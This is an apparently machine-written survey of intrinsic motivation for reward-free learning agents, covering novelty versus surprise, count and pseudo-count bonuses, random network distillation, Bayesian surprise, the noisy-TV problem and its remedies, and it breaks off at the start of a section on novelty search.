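# Novelty, diversity and interestingness as goals for agents that learn without external reward

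## What it means for an agent to find something interesting

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Most learning agents improve by using a score that somebody supplies, such as points in a game, metres walked or tests passed. Intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology, refers to learning without such a score. The agent then needs its own standard for deciding which behaviours to practise. Researchers have proposed many standards, including how new an observation is, how badly the agent predicted it, how far a behaviour differs from those the agent already has, and how interesting a person or a language model would judge it.

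The idea that an agent can find something interesting is about fifty years old. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to AM, a 1976 program in which Douglas Lenat used hand-written rules for "interestingness" to guide the search, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 curious learning systems. It now extends to agents that run on language models. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes one by Nachkov and colleagues that proposes its own tasks and keeps its memory in files. Most current agents either define interestingness relative to their own history or use a large pretrained model to judge it. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), neither kind of work compares the result with what people select.

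### A robot in a room with no task

A simulated robot might, for example, be in a walled room whose floor is a three-by-three grid of square cells. The room holds a ball, a lamp with a switch, and a screen that shows random static. Nobody has told the robot what to do.

The *state* is the situation at one moment: which cell the robot occupies, where the ball lies, whether the lamp is on. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as moving one cell to the left or pressing the switch. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. When the robot follows a policy for a while, it produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions it passes through. A *reward* is a number that arrives after each step. Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning in which the agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward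 as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the trajectories the policy produces. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

If every reward is zero, the equations still hold, but every policy has the same total reward. A robot that bumps into the wall forever scores the same as one that learns to work the lamp.

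An intrinsic reward replaces the missing external reward with a number that the robot computes from its own experience. Barto points out that this needs no new learning machinery, because the theory of reinforcement learning does not depend on where the reward signal comes from. The component that computes the signal can be inside the robot's body. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) adds that the reward may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, never hidden facts about the environment. Designers who have a task often combine intrinsic and external rewards. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) gives the weighted sum $r = \alpha r_{\text{int}} + \beta r_{\text{ext}}$ as the main approach. The robot in the room has no external reward, so its $\beta$ is zero.

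A *skill* is a behaviour the robot can repeat on demand. Aubret and colleagues write it as a policy with one extra input, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, where $g$ is a goal. For example, the same network can drive the robot to the north-east corner or to the centre, depending on which goal it is given. If nearby goals have similar representations, what the robot learns about one helps with the next. The reward for each skill is then easy to define, since it can depend on the remaining distance to the goal, but it is hard to decide which goals the robot should learn to reach.

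### Three quantities for measuring uncertainty

Much of this literature is based on three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Their unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. If the robot stands in the centre cell and picks one of its four moves at random, its next position has an entropy of 2 bits.

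*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once $Z$ is known. In the centre cell, the robot's move determines its next position, so the mutual information between them is the full 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall, so the robot stays put half the time and reaches each neighbouring cell a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. If the wheels slip so badly that the robot lands in a random neighbouring cell whatever it tries, the entropy of the next position from the centre is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is zero because the move has no influence on where the robot lands. The highest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can achieve in a given state is called *empowerment*.

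*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution, $Q$, is from another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose the lamp lights every time the robot presses the switch, but the robot's internal model gives this a probability of one-half. The divergence is 1 bit. After a few presses the model raises that probability to three-quarters, and the divergence drops to about 0.42 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the divergence, so it is not a true distance. If the lamp instead failed half the time and the model gave failure zero probability, the divergence would be infinite. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

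### Four answers from psychology

Psychologists tried to explain curiosity in animals well before anyone tried to build it into machines. In the 1940s the influential account was Clark Hull's drive theory, in which a bodily deficit such as hunger creates a drive, and whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward. The theory did not explain exploration well. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys spent many hours learning to unlatch a mechanical puzzle without food or water as a reward.

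The simplest way to repair Hull's theory was to add more drives. Harlow added one for manipulation and Montgomery one for exploration. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not drives in Hull's sense, because they don't come from a bodily deficit and no act ends them as eating ends hunger. He also noted that an exploring animal seeks out the novelty that excites it, whereas a hungry animal tries to reduce its hunger. Barto gives evidence against another possible defense of Hull, that animals learn to find exploration rewarding because it has led them to food. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little time to learn such an association, and exploration stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward fades.

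Another group of theories held that people act to reduce the mismatch between what they believe and what they perceive. But people also seek uncertainty, so a compromise was *optimal incongruity*, the idea that moderate departures from the familiar are attractive. Dember, Earl and Paradise tested this in 1957 with rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look nearly constant to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker past. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, and rats that began in the busier loop rarely switched. The rats also moved towards horizontal stripes when these were paired with plain walls, so the direction of the stripes was not the cause. The proposed explanation was that experience makes a stimulus simpler to the animal, which gradually comes to prefer more complexity.

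Infants show a similar drift. *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article in *Science*, reviews experiments in which eight-week-olds preferred a moderately complex checkerboard, while twenty-week-olds preferred one of 24 by 24 squares. The younger infants could tell the finer checkerboard from plain grey, so eyesight does not explain the difference.

White's own proposal was *competence*, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. On this view, an animal explores because it wants to have effects, and exploring gives it a stock of reusable skills. Competence theorists and prediction theorists still disagree about whether competence serves prediction or the reverse. Schmidhuber treats curiosity as a way to build a better predictive model of the world. Barto holds that control came first in evolution and that prediction is useful because it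 serves control. For example, people can't control the weather, but a forecast helps them decide whether to carry an umbrella. He leaves the question open, but a designer must soon choose an answer because the two views lead to different rewards.

Computer scientists took up Daniel Berlyne's answer most directly. He separated the properties of a stimulus into three groups. Psychophysical properties, such as colour and loudness, depend on physical energy. Ecological properties tie a stimulus to things like food and injury. He called the third group *collative variables* because each depends on collating, or comparing, pieces of information. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) describes several of them. Novelty is complete if the organism has never met the stimulus, and otherwise short-term or long-term depending on when it last did. It is absolute if no quality of the stimulus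 is familiar and relative if some are. A green ball is relatively novel to a robot that knows red balls and green lamps. Complexity depends on how many distinguishable elements a pattern has, how unlike they are, and how far the observer treats several of them as one unit. Conflict grows when competing responses are strong, incompatible and nearly equal in strength. Surprisingness and incongruity are mismatches between what the observer expected and what it perceives.

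Berlyne thought information theory could measure much of this, and a pair of his experiments shows why. He gave people literary quotations, each with two or three possible authors and the number of teachers, out of 100, who had supposedly picked each one. People were more curious with three candidates than with two, and more curious when the votes were more even. Entropy rises in the same way, from 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split to 1 bit for an even split between two candidates and 1.58 bits for an even split among three.

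Berlyne's other results make it harder to equate curiosity with a preference for novelty. After seeing two patterns for a second or less, people asked to see the more complex one again, but after three seconds or more they asked for the simpler one. They tended to find the patterns chosen after the short exposure "interesting" and those chosen after the longer one "pleasing". Novelty also wasn't always more rewarding than familiarity. Rats that could press a bar to change the light pressed an average of 11.7 times per session for an unfamiliar change and 4.8 times for a familiar one. When rats were given methamphetamine, the averages were 3.9 for the unfamiliar change and 9.0 for the familiar one. Berlyne proposed that a stimulus is most rewarding when it raises arousal by a moderate amount, and that an already agitated animal has little room for a further increase.

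### Intrinsic is not the same as internal

The advice that an agent should act "for its own sake" gives a programmer little to implement. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) recast the psychological theories as reinforcement learning and concluded that the theories were not operational and sometimes inconsistent. In a later paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they instead based a definition on Berlyne's collative variables.

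*Intrinsic* motivation can be confused with *internal* motivation, but the first term refers to the kind of reward and the second to where the reward comes from. A child who works hard on his homework to avoid punishment from his parents has external and extrinsic motivation, because the cause lies outside him and the homework is a means to something else. If he works hard because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal, since nobody is pushing him, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is still a means. His motivation is intrinsic only if he does the problems because he enjoys them, as he might enjoy a video game.

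In Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, an activity is intrinsically motivating for an agent if its interest depends primarily on comparing information from different stimuli, past or present, independently of what those stimuli mean. A reward for keeping a robot's battery full is internal, since it arises inside the robot, but it is extrinsic because it works only if a designer knows which channel measures energy. A reward for large prediction errors on any channel is intrinsic. A rough test is whether the reward formula could still run unchanged if the designer lost the labels on all the sensors.

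The test is less strict than it looks, because Oudeyer and Kaplan let the designer choose which channels enter the calculation, and a channel can carry something as refined as the presence of a face. The formula makes no reference to meaning, but the designer can choose its inputs for their meaning. For example, a robot whose only channel is the position of the ball will end up interested in the ball.

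An intrinsic reward does not always encourage exploration. Oudeyer and Kaplan's list of intrinsic rewards includes $C/E_r$, a constant divided by the prediction error, which fits their definition. It rewards the agent for situations it can already predict, so a robot that maximises it would find a blank wall and stay there.

Barto doubts that a clean line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. He draws on simulations in which Singh and colleagues searched through possible reward functions and scored each by its agents' performance on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across several environments. A function that also rewards exploration and play can produce fitter agents than one that rewards only basics such as eating. Barto infers a continuum from the rewards people call extrinsic, which have a short, direct link to survival, to those they call intrinsic, whose link is long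 and uncertain. His view can be reconciled with Oudeyer and Kaplan's. Their definition by comparison sorts reward formulas, which a designer needs when writing one, and his evolutionary account gives a reason to think that some of those formulas are worth having.

### Knowledge, competence and form

Oudeyer and Kaplan divide intrinsic measures into three classes, according to what the agent compares.

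*Knowledge-based* measures compare what the agent expected with what happened. The simplest pays the agent in proportion to its prediction error:

$$r = C \cdot E_r(t), \qquad E_r(t) = \lVert \text{predicted} - \text{actual} \rVert$$

If the robot expects the ball to roll one cell and it rolls two, the error is 1 and the reward is $C$. A related formula rewards rarity instead of error. The reward for an event $e$ is $C(1 - P(e))$, where $P(e)$ is the probability the agent estimates from its records. An event with probability 0.9 gets a reward of $0.1C$, and one with probability 0.05 gets $0.95C$. Other formulas in the class reward a fall in uncertainty or an improvement in the agent's predictions.

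*Competence-based* measures compare a goal the agent has set itself with the result it achieved. The robot decides to put the ball in the north-east corner, and when the attempt ends it measures how far the ball is from there. A reward proportional to that distance leads the robot to choose the goals it is worst at. These include impossible goals, such as getting the ball through the wall, so Oudeyer and Kaplan suggest rewarding improvement on a goal instead. An agent can also have knowledge without competence. If the lamp flashed on a timer, the robot could learn to predict every flash without being able to cause one.

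*Morphological* measures ignore memory and compare signals that are present together. Oudeyer and Kaplan's example is synchrony. Take two channels, $X$ and $Y$, say a motor command and movement in the camera image, and compute

$$d(X,Y) = \frac{H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X)}{H(X,Y)}$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. Let each channel be on or off with equal probability. If they are independent, $d$ is $(1+1)/2 = 1$. If they always agree, it is 0. The reward grows as $d$ shrinks, so a robot with this measure would be drawn to its own moving arm, where command and image change together. Oudeyer and Kaplan define the reward as a constant divided by $d$, which becomes infinite for perfectly matched channels, so a working version needs a cap.

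The classes also differ in whether their rewards fade with learning. As the robot learns, its prediction errors shrink and its goals get easier, so the same ball stops being rewarding. Synchrony doesn't depend on this learning, so a moving arm can remain as attractive as it was at first. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a fixed function that doesn't take the agent's past experience into account. This distinguishes extrinsic rewards from the first two classes much better than from synchrony.

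### New, varied, worth pursuing

People use "interesting" to mean at least three things: that an event is new, that a set of events is varied, or that something is worth pursuing. Much confusion about agents that learn without external reward comes from mixing up these meanings.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) distinguishes novelty in the world, in the agent's sensor data, and in its internal states. An event can be new in one of these and not in the others. Suppose someone repaints the ball in a shade the robot's camera cannot distinguish from the old one. The shade is new in the world, but the robot's observations contain nothing new. A better camera would detect the difference, but if the robot's internal code represents both shades as "ball", its internal state would still contain nothing new.

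Variety is a property of a set, and it can rise when nothing new happens. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), a study of how people engage with online articles, measures novelty and variety separately. It counts an article as non-redundant if its tag does not appear among the reader's past interests, and it also measures how much the article would change the entropy of everything the reader has engaged with. The same entropy measure can be applied to the robot. If it has played with the ball three times and the lamp once, the entropy of its play history is 0.81 bits. Playing with the lamp again is not new, but it would raise the entropy to 0.97 bits, while playing with the ball again would lower it to 0.72. Conversely, the robot might push the ball to a slightly different spot a hundred times. Each position would be new if measured precisely enough, but a record that listed only kinds of activity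 would have an entropy of zero.

Almost every frame on a screen of static is new, and the frames are about as varied as frames can be, but there is nothing in them to learn. Something can therefore be novel and diverse without being worth an agent's attention. Human curiosity also seems to depend on what can be learned, not on novelty alone. Liquin and Lombrozo (2024), in *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, ask the reader to imagine an unfamiliar flag outside a neighbour's house. On the second day the flag is no longer novel, but its meaning is as uncertain as before, so an account based on novelty predicts less curiosity and an account based on uncertainty predicts the same amount. In their earlier experiments, curiosity was highest where people expected to learn most, even after accounting for novelty, surprise and uncertainty. They conclude that novelty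 matters as an imperfect sign that useful learning is possible.

If that is right, a measure of interestingness is a forecast, and someone has to specify what it forecasts. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) makes this explicit. Its agent receives an immediate reward equal to the interestingness score of each mathematical object it creates, and an outer search looks for the scoring program that brings the most *extrinsic* reward in the long run. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) considers leaving the judgement to a community of agents, but objects that this only distributes the problem, since each member still has to decide what deserves attention. The robot in the room has no long-run score to check its forecasts against, so it can only use what it has seen so far to guess what it will be able to learn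 or do later.

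## Novelty and surprise

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that an observation is novel if the agent has nothing close enough to it in memory, and surprising if it differs from what the agent predicted. An observation can therefore be surprising even if the agent has met it many times before.

Novelty and surprise are easy to confuse because both depend on past experience. A neural network that has learned to predict the next observation holds that experience in its connection weights, so it can produce an expectation without searching stored observations. A prediction also usually concerns a particular moment. For example, a robot might expect a lamp to light just after it presses a switch, whereas checking memory for an observation gives the same answer whenever the observation arrives. Barto and colleagues add that novelty typically leads an animal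 to form new representations, while surprise leads it to correct its predictions.

### Cases that separate the two

A familiar event can be surprising if it violates an expectation. A driver who presses the unlock button on a car key expects the door to open, so finding it locked is surprising, even though a locked door is not novel. Psychologists produce a similar effect in the laboratory by playing a series of identical tones and then a cow's moo. Neuroscientists call the brain's response "contextual novelty", although the listeners have all heard a cow before. Barto and colleagues classify it as surprise, and they think the wrong label can mislead research. For example, dopamine neurons respond to sudden lights and tones even after many presentations. Barto and colleagues suspect that calling these responses "novelty" kept researchers from asking which brain circuits supply the predictions.

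An object can also be novel without being much of a surprise. Suppose a museum visitor who has never seen a platypus reads a sign saying there is one behind the next door. The animal is novel to the visitor, but hardly surprising. Barto and colleagues write that surprise "perhaps always" accompanies novelty, because an agent that constantly predicts what comes next cannot have predicted something it has never met. Their argument doesn't cover this case, because a description can create an expectation of something before the agent has any memory of it. The visitor may still be surprised at how small the platypus is, depending on how good the description was.

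*Surprise and novelty in the brain* (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory sequence that separates surprise from unfamiliarity. A viewer sees a red square and a red circle in alternation, and then the pattern switches to a blue square and a blue triangle. When the triangle appears for the second time, the viewer expects it but is not yet familiar with it. The triangle is no longer completely new by then, so the sequence does not test this separation at the first encounter.

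In the last case, animals learn to press a bar when the only result is that a light goes off, about as well as they do when a light comes on. When a light goes off, nothing appears that could be missing from the animal's memory, so Barto and colleagues conclude that the unexpectedness of the change is the reward. This inference is less secure, because an animal that switches off a light has affected its surroundings, which White's competence theory would also count as rewarding. Berlyne's undrugged rats also pressed more for an unfamiliar change of light than for a familiar one, so familiarity seems to matter too.

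### A formal test

Xu and colleagues proposed a criterion for telling the two apart in *Novelty is not surprise* (2021). Let $y$ be the new observation and $x$ the *cue*, meaning everything the agent could have used to predict $y$, such as its previous observation and its action. A measure of surprise must depend on the cue, and a measure of novelty must not. With simple counts, the two measures are

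$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 \frac{C(x,y)}{C(x)}, \qquad \text{novelty} = -\log_2 \frac{C(y)}{t}$$

where $C$ counts how often something has happened in $t$ steps. (In practice, small constants keep the fractions from being zero.) Suppose the robot has seen the lamp off in 50 of its 100 steps. It has pressed the switch 20 times with the lamp off, and the lamp failed to light once. If the lamp now fails again, the novelty of a dark lamp is only 1 bit, but the surprise is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits.

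There is some evidence that brains distinguish novelty from surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite recordings by Homann and colleagues from the visual cortex of mice, where a group of neurons responded strongly to new images but not to familiar images that broke a predictable pattern.

The frequency formula for novelty is more controversial, because its value rises again when something has not happened for a while. Barto and colleagues object to equating novelty with low probability. A person who lived through one house fire as a child would think another unlikely but would recognise it at once. A plain count of past encounters avoids the renewed rise in novelty, because it never goes down. However, a count gives an agent no reason to return to places it has long neglected, as the frequency formula does.

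### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward depends on $N(s)$, the number of times the agent has been in state $s$. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists $1/N(s)$ and $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ among the count bonuses from earlier work. On its hundredth visit to a state, the agent would get 0.01 from the first formula and 0.1 from the second.

To count visits, the agent needs a rule for which situations are the same state. If the robot records only which cell it is in, the room has nine states, and after 900 steps it has visited each about 100 times on average. If it also records the ball's cell and whether the lamp is on, there are $9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162$ states, with an average of about 5.6 visits each. If it records exact camera images, tiny changes in position and lighting make almost every image unique. Almost every step then earns the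 same bonus of 1, which gives the robot no guidance. Grouping too coarsely also fails, because a robot that records only its own cell gets no extra reward when it first lights the lamp.

The counting formula does not determine which way of grouping observations is right. In an example from Modirshanechi and colleagues, a familiar picture with altered contrast is a new image but may look familiar to someone who cares only about what it depicts. Researchers face the same choice when they measure the novelty of whole behaviours or ask whether two skills are the same.

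Density models let an agent avoid listing the groups by hand. A density model assigns a probability to every possible observation and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues used one to define a *pseudo-count*. Let $\rho$ be the probability the model gives an observation before seeing it this time, and $\rho'$ the probability it gives the same observation immediately afterwards. If the model were simply counting, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$ for some count $N$ out of a total $n$. Solving the two equations gives

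$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

For example, if the probability of an image rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2. An image the robot has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones. This method still groups images, but the grouping now depends on which images the model treats as similar.

### Prediction error as a reward

*Seeking the new, learning from the unexpected* (Modirshanechi, 2024) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. The formula above is an example of *Shannon surprise*, also called surprisal, which is $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ for any predictive model $p$. An outcome the agent considered certain has zero Shannon surprise, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Entropy is the average Shannon surprise.

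An agent with a camera usually produces a single best guess of the next image, because there are too many possible images to give each a probability. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, therefore used the squared prediction error as the reward:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image, $a_t$ the action, $f$ the agent's prediction and $\phi$ a network that reduces an image to a shorter list of features. If the agent treats its prediction as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, Shannon surprise equals this error up to a scale factor and an added constant.

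Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games, and compared several choices of $\phi$. *Inverse-dynamics* features come from a network trained to predict which action led from one image to the next, so they tend to keep information about what the agent can affect. Agents with these features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games. Features from a network with fixed random weights did almost as well, at 70 percent. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment.

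This result is striking because the agents never received the points, but games are a favourable place to look for it. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the remaining bricks form less predictable patterns as play goes on, and losing resets them to a pattern the agent knows well. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers make progress lead to new things. In some games, though, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than the random one.

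### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* replaces the prediction of the next image with an artificial problem. The designer creates a target network $f$ with random weights and never changes it. The target turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has met, and the reward is the remaining error:

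$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The error is small for observations that resemble the predictor's training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training the predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had been trained on, the smaller its error on new ones, so the error roughly indicates how often it has seen similar observations.

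This reward is a prediction error, but the predictor receives only the current observation, not the previous state or action. By Xu and colleagues' criterion, the reward therefore measures novelty.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must make long sequences of moves between rewards. Without access to the score, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. When Burda and colleagues combined the bonus with the game score, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. An otherwise identical agent whose bonus came from predicting the next observation averaged 400.

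*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that the method's random networks give some states larger bonuses than others before the agent has seen any of them, and that inconsistencies also appear after training. Burda and colleagues found that their agent handled short-term choices well but rarely saved keys for doors much later in the game. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept putting itself in danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest it did this because dangerous states are hard to reach and stay in, and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

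### Bayesian surprise

Shannon surprise measures how improbable an observation was. *Bayesian surprise*, which Itti and Baldi proposed, measures how much the observation changed the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with a probability $P(M)$ for each possible model $M$ of its world. After the data $D$ arrive, Bayes' theorem gives new probabilities $P(M \mid D)$, and the surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

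$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(M \mid D)\,\|\,P(M)\big)$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal prior odds, and it lands heads. The probability of this was $\frac12 \cdot \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot 1 = \frac34$, so the Shannon surprise is $-\log_2 0.75$, or 0.42 bits. The probability that the coin is fair falls from one-half to one-third, and the probability that it is two-headed rises to two-thirds. The Bayesian surprise is

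$$\tfrac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/2} + \tfrac23\log_2\frac{2/3}{1/2} \approx -0.20 + 0.28 = 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

Tails would have given 2 bits of Shannon surprise and 1 bit of Bayesian surprise, since it would have proved that the coin was fair. Averaged over both outcomes, the Bayesian surprise is about 0.31 bits. This average is the mutual information between the type of coin and the result of the toss, which is how much the agent can expect to learn about the coin from one toss.

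Barto and colleagues note that a prediction error comes before learning and drives it, whereas Bayesian surprise is available only after the agent has updated its beliefs.

Shannon surprise can be high while Bayesian surprise is zero when an agent already understands a random process. For example, a viewer might know that a screen shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures, chosen afresh each second. Each picture has a probability of 1/1,000, so its Shannon surprise is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. But the viewer learns nothing about how the screen works from any picture, so their beliefs don't change and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

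### The noisy-TV problem

An agent whose reward is Shannon surprise would receive 10 bits every second for as long as it watched that screen. Learning cannot reduce the reward, because the agent already has a perfect model. This is the *noisy-TV problem*. When an agent has a perfect model of a transition, its average reward from that transition is the transition's entropy, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random. Burda and colleagues add that the same thing can happen in a world that isn't truly random, if the agent's model is too simple or some of the relevant information is hidden.

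A count bonus is also vulnerable, but less so when there are few pictures. After 100,000 viewings, the agent has seen each of the 1,000 pictures about 100 times, and the $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus has fallen to 0.1. With real static, the bonus would barely fall, because a screen of just 200 black or white pixels has $2^{200}$ possible images, more than $10^{60}$, and the agent would almost never see one twice.

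Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in their study of curiosity across 54 environments. Their agent had to find a goal in a simulated maze of nine rooms. It never reached the goal when rewarded only for reaching it, but usually learned to reach it every time when also rewarded for prediction error. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower with both inverse-dynamics and random features. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the agent as learning to "switch channels forever", which is a little too strong, because some of Burda and colleagues' agents eventually reached the goal consistently when trained for long enough.

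Randomness in the simulator can have the same effect as the television. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The simulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so at the boundary the agent could not predict which room it would be in next.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) made a cleaner comparison in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent trains a model to predict the pattern from the cell's position. After 35,000 steps, the agent that sought prediction error had a model error of 7.11 on the learnable half, about what guessing would give, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved randomly.

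Random network distillation finished at 6.84 with pixels as input and at 2.22 with the cell's position as input. The formula was the same, so the choice of input decided whether the agent fell into the trap. The agent that counted visits finished at 5.59, worse than moving at random. This result is harder to explain because its counts did not depend on the random pixels, so noise in the observations cannot be the whole reason.

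### People near a random source

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a similar trap for people. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three discs, and had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the design made it practically certain that each person would find the same one every time. On the way to the goal, one disc led to a random image in a group of 50. From there, two discs led to another random image in the group, and the third led back out.

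The analysis covered 57 people. Those whose goal was worth 2 francs searched just as long in the fifth round as in the second, and they kept going back to the random images. An agent seeking information would have lost interest as it learned how the images worked. The 2-franc group had a reason to keep searching, because they knew better goals existed. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random images, which is more telling because they had nothing better to find. Confusion does not seem to explain this, because participants in all three groups could draw much of the map afterwards.

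Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted several learning models to people's clicks. A model based on novelty, in which people seek rarely seen images, fitted best. One based on information gain came second, and both fitted better than one based on surprise. By the last round, the novelty model predicted more than 60 percent of individual clicks, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. It has about 30 parameters, and the researchers present it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people decide.

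They also warn that their participants were looking for money, so the result may not apply to exploration without a reward. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer, Mars and colleagues let people explore freely. Participants stayed longer where they were learning more, and both expected learning and perceptual novelty influenced where they went next. People may therefore resist a noisy television better when they are not looking for a reward.

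### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies try to separate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and can be reduced with more data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and cannot. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared several methods on a simulated task in which a car drives in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and recorded the share each agent visited. In the noisy version of the task, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation.

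| What the agent seeks | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise | Relative loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% | The agent can trigger the noise itself |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% | The noise estimate needs a lot of data |
| Random network distillation error | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% | Random observations keep looking new |
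| Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% | The agent must first build a varied memory |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% | The agent must train and run every model |

Inverse-dynamics features should filter out static unrelated to the agent. They fail here because the static reveals which action the agent took, so keeping it helps predict that action. Random network distillation avoids having to predict random transitions, but it cannot remove randomness from the observation itself.

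Disagreement works because models that have all learned a random process predict the same average, even though each is wrong about the next outcome. It did best in the table, but it requires training several models. Hou and colleagues proposed their own method, which rewards learning progress and visited 67.0 percent of the bins when noise was present. The difference between that and 61.0 percent is smaller than the variation between the method's five runs.

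The evidence on subtracting the noise is mixed. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that, in a set of simple rooms, a television the agent could switch on hardly affected this method but greatly reduced the number of states that a plain prediction-error agent visited. Hou and colleagues' experiment with images of digits suggests one reason why results differ. The agent needed about 400 training steps to learn how noisy the random transition was, and until then the method rewarded noise and learnable events differently, which can waste much of a short run.

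Rewarding Bayesian surprise would solve the problem in principle, because noise that the agent understands would bring no reward. However, the agent would have to keep a probability for every model it considers possible. Approximations exist for neural networks, but Hou and colleagues say they require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

Bhaskara and Wang offer a substitute that needs less computation. They train a second network to estimate how much prediction error will remain in each situation once learning has finished, and they subtract this estimate from the current error. Their agent finished at 1.86 in the grid world, close to the 1.74 of a version that knew the true noise level. They have not yet tested it on anything larger. The estimate depends on what the agent's model can learn, so an agent with a small network would treat a pattern too hard for that network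 as noise and stop looking at it.

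## Novelty among behaviours

*Novelty search* scores a whole attempt, whereas the rewards described so far score one observation at a time. The robot follows one policy until its time runs out, and the score depends on how far the result is from the results of other attempts. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced the method in 2008 as a form of evolutionary search, which keeps a population of policies and copies some of them with random changes (mutations). Evolutionary search normally copies the policies with the highest *fitness*, a score for progress on a task, but novelty search copies those with the most unusual behaviour, regardless of their progress.

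### How novelty search works

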